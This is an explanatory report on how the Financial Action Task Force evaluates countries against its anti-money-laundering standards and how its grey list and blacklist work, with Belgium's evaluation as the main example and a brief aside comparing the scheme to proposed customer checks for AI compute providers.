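# FATF mutual evaluations and grey-listing as an international compliance mechanism

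## What the FATF is and how its lists began

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It has countries review one another against those standards, and three times a year it names the countries that fall seriously short. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through banks, companies or purchases until they look like lawful income. A drug trafficker might record cash as a restaurant's takings, send it to a company account abroad and buy a flat with it.

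### A task force without a treaty

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 because they were worried about drug money. The United Nations had estimated the world's drug proceeds at $300 billion for 1987, many countries had no law against laundering, and money was often hard to trace once it crossed a border. The task force started with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. These details come from *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's own thirtieth-anniversary history, which is more useful for facts than for judging the organisation's success.

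The FATF now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. Two of them, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, are organisations. The FATF has suspended Russia and kept the suspension in place at its June 2026 meeting (FATF, 2026).

Most countries are not FATF members and take part through nine regional bodies, which are modelled on the FATF and evaluate their own members. Six of these cover Asia and the Pacific, the Caribbean, Eurasia, Europe, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa. The other three cover West Africa, Central Africa, and Eastern and Southern Africa. Some countries belong to several bodies. China, for example, is in the FATF, the Asia/Pacific body and the Eurasian one. The whole network includes more than 200 jurisdictions, all of which have committed to the FATF's standards. The FATF prefers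 the word "jurisdictions" to "countries" because places like the Cayman Islands have their own financial laws.

The FATF makes its decisions at the Plenary, a meeting of members normally held in February, June and October. The Plenary adopts standards and evaluations and decides which countries go on the lists. By 2019 a typical meeting week involved some 700 officials and 180 papers. Under the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the Plenary decides by consensus, so a few determined members can delay decisions. Regional bodies may attend, including closed sessions, but only as "associate members". A country that belongs only to a regional body can therefore be listed without having represented itself at the Plenary, and some of these countries complain about this.

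The FATF has very little legal basis. It was founded by a short paragraph in the part of the 1989 summit declaration that deals with drugs. A legal commentary, Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), finds no treaty behind the organisation and no binding force in its recommendations. The FATF operated under a series of fixed terms until 2019, when ministers made its mandate open-ended but kept a clause stating that the mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. Members make a political promise to implement the standards in full, to undergo evaluation and to let the FATF publish the result. The FATF cannot fine a government that breaks this promise, and it has no authority over any bank.

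The UN Security Council can, however, make parts of the standard binding on every state. Marshall Billingslea, the FATF's president in 2019, said Resolution 2462 of that year did this for the principle that countries must criminalise all types of terrorist financing. The Recommendations on financial sanctions against terrorists and weapons proliferators also rest on Security Council resolutions, which UN members are legally obliged to carry out. In these areas the legal duty comes from the UN, while the FATF sets out the measures and checks whether countries take them.

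### What the 40 Recommendations ask

The FATF Recommendations, the 40 standards that countries commit to put into law and practice, date from 1990. ESAAMLG, the regional body for Eastern and Southern Africa, lists revisions in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2012. The Plenary also amends individual Recommendations. In June 2026, for example, it changed the one on terrorist sanctions so that these sanctions do not block humanitarian aid.

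According to *FATF*, a summary by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI, the FATF's standards first covered drug money, then expanded to the proceeds of all serious crime in 1996 and to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The financing of weapons of mass destruction was added in 2012 and crypto-assets in 2018. A government that signed up in the early 1990s therefore now has a much larger commitment than it first accepted, without having ratified anything.

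The Recommendations are addressed to governments, but private firms do much of the work. A country must make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes and impose know-your-customer rules on its banks, which require them to establish who their customers are and what risk they pose. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Banks must report transactions they suspect of involving criminal or terrorist money to a financial intelligence unit, a national agency that collects and analyses the reports for investigators. Casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and lawyers send reports too.

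Suppose a company that describes itself as a small importer opens a bank account, then starts receiving large sums from abroad that leave the same day. The bank should already know who owns or controls the company, and it should report the pattern to the intelligence unit, which can compare the report with others about the same person and alert the police. A supervisor should be checking that the bank does the same for its other customers. A country can impose all these duties by law and still catch nobody, because the supervisor never visits or nobody acts on the reports.

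The FATF says that evaluations in the 2000s found many countries that had copied the requirements into law and treated compliance as a box-ticking exercise. Since 2013 evaluators have therefore rated results as well as laws. Results are hard to judge, partly because the Recommendations now rest on a "risk-based approach", under which countries and firms should put most effort where the danger is greatest and have some latitude in deciding where that is. Two countries can therefore do quite different things and both be compliant.

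### The first list, 2000 to 2006

The FATF began monitoring its own members in 1991, first through self-assessment and then through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries review one country's system and publish a report with ratings. Neither process covered financial centres outside its membership. In 2000 the FATF targeted those centres directly with an exercise on "non-cooperative countries and territories".

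The FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes the procedure. Member governments chose which jurisdictions to review based on their own experience with them. Four regional groups of officials from member governments collected each jurisdiction's laws and compared them with 25 criteria on preventing, detecting and punishing money laundering. The jurisdiction could comment on the draft report and argue its case in person. The Plenary then decided whether to list it. The FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and listed 23 of them, 15 in the first year and 8 in the second. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list.

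All 23 listed countries eventually changed their rules to the FATF's satisfaction, which is a lot for an organisation with no formal powers over them. This record has contributed to the FATF's reputation for getting results. However, the FATF itself judged when a country had done enough, and nobody knows what the same governments would have done without a listing.

Two of the first countries on the list, Russia and Israel, later became FATF members. Russia had joined by 2003 and supplied the FATF's president ten years later. The FATF's 2019 history, published a few years before Russia's suspension, presents the country as a success story. Israel joined in December 2018. Shlomit Wagman, who headed Israel's anti-laundering authority, credited the FATF's pressure with a "paradigm shift" in the country's legal system. She was writing for the FATF's own anniversary volume just after Israel's admission,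 so she was unlikely to be harsh, but her account is direct testimony from an official that the pressure mattered.

Objections came early. According to a 2001 IMF paper, the Fund's directors were willing to recognise the Recommendations as the right standard, provided that assessments were "uniform, cooperative, and voluntary". The listing exercise seems to have met none of these conditions, since members chose non-members for review without asking for their consent.

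The FATF and the IMF then struck a bargain. The FATF wanted the IMF and the World Bank, which already inspected financial systems around the world, to use its standard. In June 2002 its incoming president told the IMF's board that, if the two institutions took up full assessments, the FATF was prepared to state that it had no plans "at present" for another round of listing. In July the board adopted the standard on four conditions (IMF 2002). Three concerned the method of assessment, and the fourth was that the FATF start no further listing round, at least during a 12-month pilot. Several directors thought this too weak and wanted the FATF to add that it did not expect to resume after the pilot either, and to promise not to assess any country without that country's consent. In March 2004 the board made the assessments a regular part of the Fund's work (IMF 2015).

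Other critics charged that politics played too large a part in deciding which jurisdictions were listed, according to *FATF passes NCCT list to World Bank and IMF*, a trade-press report from about the same time. The jurisdictions still on the list were the Cook Islands, Indonesia, Myanmar, Nauru, Nigeria and the Philippines, none of which had much influence in the FATF.

The FATF says the exercise ended because the last listed country had fixed its deficiencies. The political scientist Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can’t do without legitimacy*, argues that the FATF suspended the list because critics attacked it as illegitimate, even though it had greatly improved compliance. The dates fit Hülsse's account better, since the FATF stopped reviewing new countries after 2001, five years before it removed the last country from the list. But the IMF's condition dates from 2002, so it can explain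 why listing did not restart better than why it stopped.

Hülsse also argues, more broadly, that countries comply in substance only with rules they regard as legitimate. If so, a list that frightens governments into passing laws may produce compliance only on paper, which is what evaluators were finding in the 2000s.

### The two lists that replaced it

The FATF resumed listing through a system that grew out of a new review group it set up in 2007. The system has two public lists, which the FATF updates after each Plenary.

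The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is for countries that have serious gaps and have agreed to an action plan, a set of reforms with deadlines that they must complete before they are removed from the list. The blacklist, "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", is for the worst cases. The FATF asks all other countries to protect themselves against blacklisted countries with enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and payments connected with the listed country) or, more severely, with countermeasures.

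Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the blacklist contained only three countries on 30 October 2026: Iran and North Korea, both subject to countermeasures, and Myanmar, subject to enhanced due diligence. The grey list changes far more often. The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from it that same day, and had added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June.

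The main change since the first list is how a country gets listed. A poor mutual evaluation can now bring a country under review, and the evaluation uses the same method for members and non-members. The grey list also involves a commitment from the country's government, though the government is not entirely free to refuse, since it knows the alternative is the blacklist. The procedure therefore now includes some of what the IMF's directors asked for.

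### The chain from standard to reform

How is a published list supposed to change a country's laws? The FATF's account comes down to five steps.

1. Countries commit to a common standard.
2. Experts from other countries review how well each one meets it.
3. The FATF publishes the names of those that fall badly short.
4. Banks and other firms treat the listing as a warning, and make business with the country dearer or stop it.
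5. The government reforms in order to get off the list.

The fourth step is supposed to supply the force through market enforcement, which is pressure on a government from private firms that react to a public rating or list. The FATF's history confidently describes trading partners that face higher costs or can no longer do business at all.

Some of what looks like a private market reaction may be indirect state pressure, however. When the lists changed in October 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and risk policies. An American bank that ignored the list would be ignoring its own regulator's advice. If state pressure is part of the reaction, the scheme depends on a few governments with large financial centres being willing to tell their financial institutions to take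 the lists into account.

Reform can also happen without the fourth step. The FATF believes that the prospect of a listing is enough to move governments, which would mean that some of the effect comes before any bank acts. It also describes listing as a "wake-up call" for countries with modest financial sectors that had put employment, education or health care first. On that account, listing works by drawing attention more than through money, though this could do harm if the health ministry needed the officials more. Reform after a listing is therefore weak evidence that banks caused it, and the links need to be tested separately.

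People who work on AI governance are interested in this chain because they see a similar problem. Some proposals would make compute providers, the cloud and data-centre firms that rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models, check their customers much as banks do. If only one country required the checks, a customer with something to hide could rent from a provider elsewhere, just as launderers look for banks that don't check theirs. The FATF got most of the world to accept roughly the same duties for private firms without negotiating a treaty.

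## How a mutual evaluation is carried out and rated

A country usually reaches the grey list through a mutual evaluation, which takes about a year and a half. The assessors go through the country's laws, statistics and case files, visit it for about three weeks and give it 51 ratings, one for each of the 40 Recommendations and one for each of 11 results its system should achieve. The current round of evaluations, the fifth, began in 2024 and should end in June 2031. The FATF (2024) set the timetable and the rules of debate in its procedures for the round, and most recently amended those procedures in June 2026.

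### The assessors

A team normally has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law-enforcement expert. Most come from FATF members, all must pass a training course, and FATF secretariat staff support them. Governments have to supply the assessors. The FATF calculates a minimum contribution for each member, and a member that is still short when the round ends will have to pay for the difference.

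Every government that sends assessors will face its own evaluation, which could make the assessors lenient. But an official who has had to defend a weak system at home knows where to look for weaknesses in another country's. The FATF requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and it picks the outside reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own.

Other bodies sometimes lead an evaluation or join the FATF in carrying it out. In February 2026 the Plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore. The IMF led the Austrian evaluation, and the Asia/Pacific regional body took part in the Singaporean one (FATF, 2026). In a joint evaluation, the FATF generally provides three assessors and the regional body one or two. The FATF Plenary debates the report first, and its view is presumed to be final. The FATF expects the IMF or the World Bank to lead about one evaluation of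 a member each year, and the Plenary must approve the result before it counts.

### From the first submission to publication

The main steps in the FATF's timetable are these:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 months before the Plenary | The country and the secretariat agree a broad timetable |
| 7 months before the visit | The FATF confirms the team; the country submits an account of its risks and of changes to its laws |
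| 6 months before the visit | The team sends out a draft note on where it will concentrate |
| 5 months before the visit | The country receives a first draft of the analysis of its laws |
| 4 months before the visit | The country submits its evidence of results |
| 3 months before the visit | The country and the outside reviewers receive a second draft on the laws, with preliminary ratings |
| 2 months before the visit | The team sends the country its first findings on results, with questions |
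| The visit | The team spends 13 to 16 working days in the country |
| 5 weeks after the visit | The country receives a first draft of the full report and has four weeks to reply |
| 16 weeks before the Plenary | The country and the reviewers receive a second draft |
| 9 weeks before the Plenary | The team and the country meet to settle disagreements |
| 6 weeks before the Plenary | All delegations receive the draft and have two weeks to comment |
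| The Plenary | Members debate the report for three to four hours and adopt it |
| 6 weeks after the Plenary | The FATF publishes the report, if nobody has raised serious concerns |

Throughout the evaluation, the burden of proof is on the government, which must show, for example, that its prosecutors deal with requests from abroad. Belgium was one of the first two members to go through the new round. According to the FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025), its authorities gave good informal help to foreign counterparts. But Belgium lacked complete figures for its public prosecutors' offices, so it could not show that it systematically cooperated when cases required it, particularly in the districts outside Brussels. It received only a moderate rating for international cooperation.

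The note on where to concentrate strongly influences the rest of the evaluation. The team bases it on the country's own account of its risks, outside sources, and feedback from other governments about their dealings with the country. If smuggling across a shared border is a concern, for example, the team might ask the neighbour's customs service. The country sees the other governments' feedback and can respond to it. The team tries to agree the note with the country but makes the final decision, and it later uses the same conclusions to decide how much weight to give each risk in the ratings.

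The analysis of laws starts from the previous evaluation. The team re-examines a Recommendation if the country has changed its rules or the FATF has changed the standard. Otherwise it generally carries the old findings forward, although it can reopen them if it has doubts. This leaves more time to examine results, but an old mistake may survive into the new report. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards a rating. The team may mention a bill still before parliament but cannot give credit for it, so a government has good reason to pass legislation quickly before the assessors arrive.

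During the visit, the assessors spend nine or ten days meeting ministries, the financial intelligence unit, police, prosecutors, customs officers and supervisors, as well as a sample of banks, casinos, estate agents, lawyers and other private firms. They can ask to meet the firms without officials present, since a bank may be reluctant to criticise its supervisor in front of them. The assessors then spend two or three days drafting and agree preliminary ratings before they leave. At the closing meeting, they give the government a written summary of their main findings.

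At least 29 weeks of drafting and argument follow. The FATF wants reports of no more than 100 pages, plus a technical annex of up to 60. The Belgian report ran to 309 pages, according to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), an article from ACAMS, an association of anti-laundering specialists.

Publication has also been slow. The Plenary adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia on 24 October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and the Belgian report came out on 16 December, seven and a half weeks later. The FATF adopted the Austrian, Italian and Singaporean reports in mid-February 2026 and scheduled them for publication in April and May. It adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June and planned to publish them in September and October. A bank reading a new report therefore sees the country as it was most of a year earlier. This delay matters less than the years before the next evaluation, during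 which the same ratings remain the most complete public account of the country's system.

### The two scales

Assessors rate a country's technical compliance with each Recommendation, meaning whether it has the required laws and institutions. They first mark each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met, then choose an overall rating for the Recommendation. The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained* defines "compliant" as having no shortcomings, "largely compliant" as having minor ones, "partially compliant" as having moderate ones and "non-compliant" as having major ones. A requirement can also be "not applicable".

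The FATF added the effectiveness scale in 2013 to expose compliance that existed only on paper. On this scale the assessors rate how far the country achieves each of the 11 results, the Immediate Outcomes:

- High: the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs minor improvements.
- Substantial: it achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements.
- Moderate: it achieves the outcome to some extent and needs major improvements.
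- Low: it achieves the outcome barely or not at all and needs fundamental improvements.

The word "moderate" is easy to misread. It is the second-lowest grade, and a country that receives it has a lot to fix.

Belgium's ratings illustrate both scales. The 2015 column comes from the previous evaluation, *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2015).

| Immediate Outcome, in plain words | Belgium 2015 | Belgium 2025 |
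|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorities understand the country's risks, coordinate and put their effort where the risks are | Substantial | Moderate |
| 2. Authorities cooperate with other countries on information, investigations and legal assistance | Substantial | Moderate |
| 3. Supervisors oversee banks and other financial firms, and the firms carry out their checks | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. The same holds for lawyers, accountants, estate agents, casinos and similar businesses | Moderate | Moderate |
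| 5. Authorities can quickly find out who owns and controls companies and trusts | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6. Investigators make good use of suspicious-transaction reports and other financial intelligence | Substantial | Substantial |
| 7. Authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, and courts punish it | Moderate | Moderate |
| 8. Authorities trace, freeze and confiscate criminal assets | Moderate | Moderate |
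| 9. Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish terrorist financing | Substantial | Substantial |
| 10. Authorities and firms freeze terrorists' funds promptly, and authorities protect charities from abuse | Moderate | Moderate |
| 11. Authorities and firms enforce UN financial sanctions against weapons proliferators | Moderate | Moderate |

Belgium did well on technical compliance in 2025. The assessors rated it compliant with 13 Recommendations, largely compliant with 20, partially compliant with 6 and non-compliant with 1. The non-compliant rating was for new technologies, which is consistent with the finding that Belgium had assigned no authority to license and supervise crypto-asset firms.

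The gap between the two scales is clearest in the supervision of banks. Belgium got the top technical rating for how it regulates and supervises financial institutions, and for the powers of its supervisors. Yet the assessors found that supervisors rarely imposed administrative penalties and published almost no decisions, or published them without names. A bank that broke the rules had little reason to fear a fine or bad publicity. The assessors rated the outcome on financial firms as moderate.

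After ten years of reform, none of Belgium's effectiveness ratings had gone up and two had gone down. The lower ratings may reflect stricter assessment rather than worse performance, because the FATF has put more weight on results in the new round. Outcomes 3 and 4 also differ slightly from their 2015 versions, because the FATF has since redrawn them to separate financial firms from other businesses. Still, the two columns suggest that better laws were not enough to raise the effectiveness ratings.

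Malaysia seems to have fared better. *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, a RegTech Analyst trade article that draws on an analysis by Moody's, describes notable improvements in the country's technical ratings and on several of the Immediate Outcomes. The new method therefore does not lower every country's ratings.

### How assessors arrive at one rating

The FATF breaks each outcome into "core issues", questions that the assessors must answer. For outcome 7, on money-laundering cases, for example, they ask in substance whether the authorities detect and investigate laundering, whether the cases match the country's main risks, whether prosecutors win convictions, and whether the penalties are enough to deter people.

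Four months before the visit, the government answers each of these questions in writing. It sends statistics on investigations, prosecutions, convictions and sentences, along with case summaries showing how investigators work. The assessors compare this material with the country's risks, send back their first findings and ask for whatever is missing. During the visit, they can put the same questions to the police officers and prosecutors who handle the cases. The assessors count only results the system has produced by the end of the visit, so a promising investigation that has just opened has little effect on the rating.

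A country's rating depends on how well its convictions match its main risks, as well as on how many there are. Suppose two countries each report 100 convictions, and in both the biggest danger is professional launderers who move money for drug gangs. In the first country, most of the convictions are of street dealers who put their own takings in the bank. In the second, a third are of accountants and company directors who worked for the gangs, so it should get the better rating.

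Belgium's main risks included professional launderers, drug trafficking and organised crime networks. Its authorities were short of staff and money, and they had been choosing laundering cases by whether an investigation was likely to pay for itself. This drew them towards cases with assets they could seize quickly and away from complicated ones. Belgium was largely compliant on the laundering offence and fully compliant on the powers and responsibilities of investigators, so the law was not the obstacle. The assessors concluded that the authorities needed people, money and technology to go after the causes of the crime, and they rated the outcome moderate.

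No formula converts the answers on the core issues into a final rating. The team judges whether the country achieves the outcome "to a large extent" or only "to some extent". Two competent teams with the same file could reasonably disagree, which gives a government unhappy with its rating room to dispute it.

### How far the Plenary can change a rating

Delegations see the draft six weeks before the Plenary and can object to anything in it. The co-chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group, a working group of the Plenary, then consult the country and the assessors and choose the issues for debate, usually five and at most seven. The working group debates these issues first, and the Plenary takes up any that remain.

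The Plenary can order a change to the report only by consensus, so the assessors' rating stands unless the members agree to alter it. A government that wants a better rating must persuade every delegation, and any delegation that thinks the original rating was right can refuse to agree. The rule also protects a country from rivals who want to lower its rating.

The adopted text is a report of the FATF, and the Plenary rather than the assessors makes the final decision on its wording. If the Plenary does not adopt the draft, the assessors, the country and the secretariat have to prepare amendments. When these are extensive, the Plenary can postpone adoption until its next meeting.

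Most of the bargaining is probably over by the time of the Plenary. The government has already commented on two drafts about its laws and two drafts of the full report, and has met the assessors face to face. The assessors are supposed to explain how they used its evidence and to say clearly when they will not change their minds. The drafts and comments are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many ratings change. The government argues for higher ratings at every stage, while the reviewers and other delegations, who might argue for lower ones, take part only occasionally and have less at stake.

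### Keeping the ratings consistent

A moderate rating should mean the same for Belgium as for Malaysia, even though different people awarded the ratings. Consistency is harder to achieve across the whole network, where nine regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank also carry out assessments. The FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) sets core elements that all of them must follow but allows some flexibility in the arrangements.

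Three outside reviewers check each evaluation, generally two from the FATF and one from another assessment body. They comment on the plan for the evaluation, the second draft on the country's laws and the second draft of the full report. On the full report, they look at whether the analysis supports the ratings and whether it conflicts with earlier FATF decisions. They can't change anything themselves, but the assessors must respond to their substantive comments. The country also sees the comments, which makes it harder for the assessors to ignore a good criticism.

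After a report is adopted, it goes through a final check. FATF members, regional bodies and observers have two weeks to report a serious problem, such as a rating that plainly contradicts the analysis or credit for a law that was not in force. If two of them raise the same specific concern, and at least one took part in adopting the report, the working group's co-chairs examine it. A concern that survives this stage goes to the working group and then to the Plenary, which can demand corrections. The FATF can hold up publication of a regional body's or the IMF's report in the same way. The FATF says the purpose is to keep poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand".

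These checks should catch errors that a careful reader could find in the text. They are much less likely to catch a team that was consistently half a grade stricter than other teams and gave sensible reasons each time. Small differences between two countries' ratings therefore deserve some caution, as do studies that compare ratings with levels of crime.

### What the fifth round changes

The FATF redesigned its evaluations in 2022, after reviewing how effective countries' systems were. *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness*, a summary of that review by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the main problems as poor awareness of risk outside the financial sector, weak arrangements for revealing who owns companies, and difficulty investigating and prosecuting offences.

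The new cycle lasts six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average, according to the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. The Plenary normally handles two or three reports at a meeting and should meet 18 times between October 2025 and June 2031, which leaves room for 36 to 54 reports. At two reports a meeting, it would fall two short of covering the FATF's 38 member countries. It handled seven in the first three meetings, which is just about fast enough to cover them all.

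The FATF now schedules evaluations according to a country's level of risk and the relative size of its economy and financial sector, as well as the time since its last assessment (FATF, 2022). Assessors also have to concentrate on the largest risks within each country, because the FATF is concerned that authorities can otherwise build a good record in low-risk areas, where investigations are easier to open and convictions easier to win. For a similar reason, assessors now rate banks separately from lawyers, casinos and other businesses, so that a well-run banking sector can no longer offset a neglected property market in the same rating.

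Each report now comes with a roadmap of "key recommended actions", which the country has three years to complete. The roadmap should normally contain no more than two or three actions for each outcome rated low or moderate. Belgium's roadmap includes more resources and better technology for those who investigate and prosecute money laundering, a strategy for the country's main risks, and a specific effort against transnational criminal networks. When the report is published, the FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister with a letter. The secretariat sends a copy of that letter to the head of the country's delegation every year until follow-up ends.

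How closely the FATF watches depends on the ratings. Regular follow-up is the default, and under it the country reports on its own progress after three years. Enhanced follow-up is stricter, because experts from other countries analyse the progress and grade each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. Any one of these results is enough to put a country there:

- five or more ratings of partially compliant
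- one or more ratings of non-compliant
- a rating of partially compliant on any of six core Recommendations, which cover the laundering offence, the terrorist-financing offence, terrorist sanctions, customer checks, record keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions
- a moderate rating on six or more outcomes
- a low rating on one or more outcomes

Belgium met four of the five conditions, having no low ratings, and went into enhanced follow-up. Much worse results would have sent it to the group that prepares the grey list.

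A member that has not at least largely addressed every action after three years faces escalating pressure. The FATF first sends a high-level mission to meet ministers. If that fails, it issues a public statement that the country falls short of the standards, and the Plenary can raise the question of suspending the country's membership. The FATF describes these measures as automatic, which should make it harder for a well-connected government to avoid them.

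One remaining weakness is that a government can get better ratings sooner by changing its laws than by improving its results on the 11 outcomes. A country that changes its laws can ask for a better technical rating during follow-up, but assessors do not rate the outcomes again until the next full evaluation. Belgium could complete its entire roadmap by 2028 and still carry nine moderate ratings into the 2030s, although the published analysis of its progress would give it some credit.

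## How a country is put on the grey list and taken off it

A country with very poor ratings normally gets a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it. If it has not done enough by then, it goes on the grey list and stays there until it has carried out its action plan and a team has visited to check. Getting from a poor evaluation to removal usually takes more than three years.

The FATF runs this process through its International Co-operation Review Group. The group's regional "joint groups" of officials from different countries do much of the detailed work, following each case and proposing the next step.

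### The referral thresholds

Under the October 2024 version of the FATF procedures, the Plenary refers a country to the review group if its evaluation meets any one of four tests:

- 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant
- 3 or more of the six core Recommendations (numbers 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20) rated partially compliant or non-compliant
- 9 or more of the 11 Immediate Outcomes rated low or moderate, with at least 2 of them low
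- 6 or more of the 11 Immediate Outcomes rated low

Belgium had only seven weak technical ratings, well short of 15, but it was closer to referral than that number implies because it was rated moderate on nine outcomes. If the assessors had rated two of those as low, Belgium would have met the third test. Two borderline judgements could therefore determine whether a country goes into enhanced follow-up or faces a possible listing.

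A country can also come under review if it belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it does not allow timely publication of its evaluation. Any delegation with "direct and specific knowledge" of a problem can also nominate a country. The grounds include a substantial risk of money laundering, persistent failure to help foreign investigators and backsliding after an evaluation. The delegation must give its reasons in writing at least a month before the review group meets, and the Plenary decides whether to accept the nomination. A nominated country gets no observation period.

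### Which countries get priority

A country that meets one of the tests does not necessarily face a listing. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria in order to concentrate on countries that could do the most harm to the international financial system. According to FATF (2024), the review group now gives priority to a country in any of these categories:

- FATF members
- countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, unless they have two or fewer banks
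- countries with financial-sector assets above $10 billion

The FATF measures a country's assets by "broad money", which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy. Other countries that meet a referral test go into a "pool", where their regional body follows their progress. The FATF secretariat reports on the risks in these countries at every Plenary, and the review group can take up any country in the pool at any time.

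Least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, get special treatment even if they have more than $10 billion in broad money, but the FATF's announcement and its procedures describe this treatment differently. According to the announcement, the FATF leaves these countries out unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Under the procedures, a country goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. The procedures are therefore much less generous, because a single delegation could block consensus and keep a poor country under active review.

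If a least developed country comes under active review, it gets two years of observation instead of one, with a progress update halfway through. The review group can shorten this period to 12 months only if it agrees unanimously.

The FATF expects the changes to halve the number of "low-capacity" countries that it lists in the current round. The present grey list can't be used to test this forecast, because the latest additions had their evaluations in 2024, before the first reports of the new round.

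### The observation year

For an FATF member, the observation period starts when the Plenary adopts its evaluation. For a member of a regional body, it starts when the FATF Plenary adopts the country's roadmap of key recommended actions, usually at the next meeting. The joint group can amend that roadmap before the Plenary adopts it.

During the year, the country works on its roadmap with the organisation that evaluated it. It then reports to the joint group, which grades its progress on each action. A country that has at least largely addressed every action leaves the process without appearing on the grey list.

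The joint group must reach consensus to release a country in this way. If it can't agree, it draws up a revised roadmap, called an action plan in the FATF's public statements, with a deadline for each remaining action. The FATF asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to the plan, and the country goes on the grey list once the Plenary has adopted it.

The FATF added four countries in 2026. The figures below come from the statements in FATF (2026).

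| Country | Evaluation adopted | Listed | Months between | Groups of actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | June 2024 | February 2026 | 20 | 3 |
| Papua New Guinea | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 | 7 |
| Iraq | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | December 2024 | June 2026 | 18 | 9 |

Kuwait seems to have used its time well. The FATF credited it with significant progress on the "vast majority" of the assessors' recommendations, and its plan has only three groups of actions: better reporting by estate agents and dealers in precious metals, accurate information on beneficial owners, and more money-laundering cases involving cash carried across borders. Papua New Guinea had made progress on only some of its recommendations and got a longer plan. The groups of actions vary in size, so the comparison is rough. Kuwait still went on the same list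 as the others, and its name there does not show how little it had left to do.

### What an action plan asks for

Most plans focus on results. Of the 18 countries on the grey list at the end of October 2026, 16 were still working through their plans. Fourteen of the 16 had to increase or improve their investigations or prosecutions of money laundering, and 12 had to improve their information on beneficial owners or punish companies that withheld it. Plans also commonly require closer supervision of banks, casinos and estate agents, better use of financial intelligence, and faster freezing of terrorists' assets.

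A government can pass a law in a few months if it controls parliament, but a complicated laundering case can take years to reach court. Under many plans, a country therefore has to show "an increase" in investigations and prosecutions, which the FATF can measure before the trials finish. To keep police from reaching the target with easy cases, some plans also require the cases to match the country's risks. Laos, for example, has to concentrate on cross-border crime.

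The country reports to its joint group as its deadlines approach. If no deadline falls in the first two meeting cycles, it reports at every second Plenary. If it misses the deadlines for most of its actions, it has to report at every Plenary. Countries without an immediate deadline can postpone a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026. The FATF then reprints its old statement about the country, which can be several months out of date.

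### The visit and removal

When the review group thinks a country has completed its plan, it recommends an on-site visit. The visiting team has at least five people who have followed the case, including a co-chair of the joint group, and normally stays for two days. It meets officials, private firms and a minister, and visits the financial intelligence unit where relevant. The team needs to establish that the reforms are in place, that the authorities are keeping them up, and that the government intends to continue.

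The visit lasts two days, compared with three weeks for a mutual evaluation. The team can check that an office exists and has staff, or ask a prosecutor about recent cases, but it has to rely on earlier progress reports for most of its evidence. It then writes up its findings, and if the review group and the Plenary are satisfied, the country leaves the list and returns to ordinary monitoring by the FATF or its regional body.

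This last stage can be quick. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) records an initial finding in February 2026 that Algeria had substantially completed its plan, and the FATF removed Algeria from the list in June. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco reached the same point in June and left the list in October.

The FATF does not remove a country from the list without visiting it first. Syria and Yemen made their commitments in February 2010, and by June 2014 the FATF had found that both had completed their action plans. It has been unable to visit because of the security situation, so both have now waited more than 12 years for the final check. Their continued listing is therefore poor evidence of any failure by their governments since then, though the FATF could hardly certify reforms in a country at war without seeing them.

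### How the blacklist differs

The FATF says that it does not call for enhanced due diligence against grey-listed countries, and asks governments only to take the listing into account when they analyse risk. It also says that its standards do not envisage de-risking, in which a bank drops a whole class of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each.

A blacklisting does come with an instruction, which can be milder or more severe. In the milder form, the FATF calls on its members to tell their financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence. A bank might then ask a customer for proof of where the money came from, require a senior manager to approve the account, and watch the payments more closely, but it can still do business with the country.

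Countermeasures go further and restrict business with the listed country. A government might forbid that country's banks to open branches, stop its own banks from opening branches there, or make its own banks close the correspondent accounts through which they provide payment services to banks in the listed country. The FATF gives examples like these in its notes to Recommendation 19, on higher-risk countries, but leaves governments some choice. For Iran, it names four specific countermeasures, according to Newsroom America.

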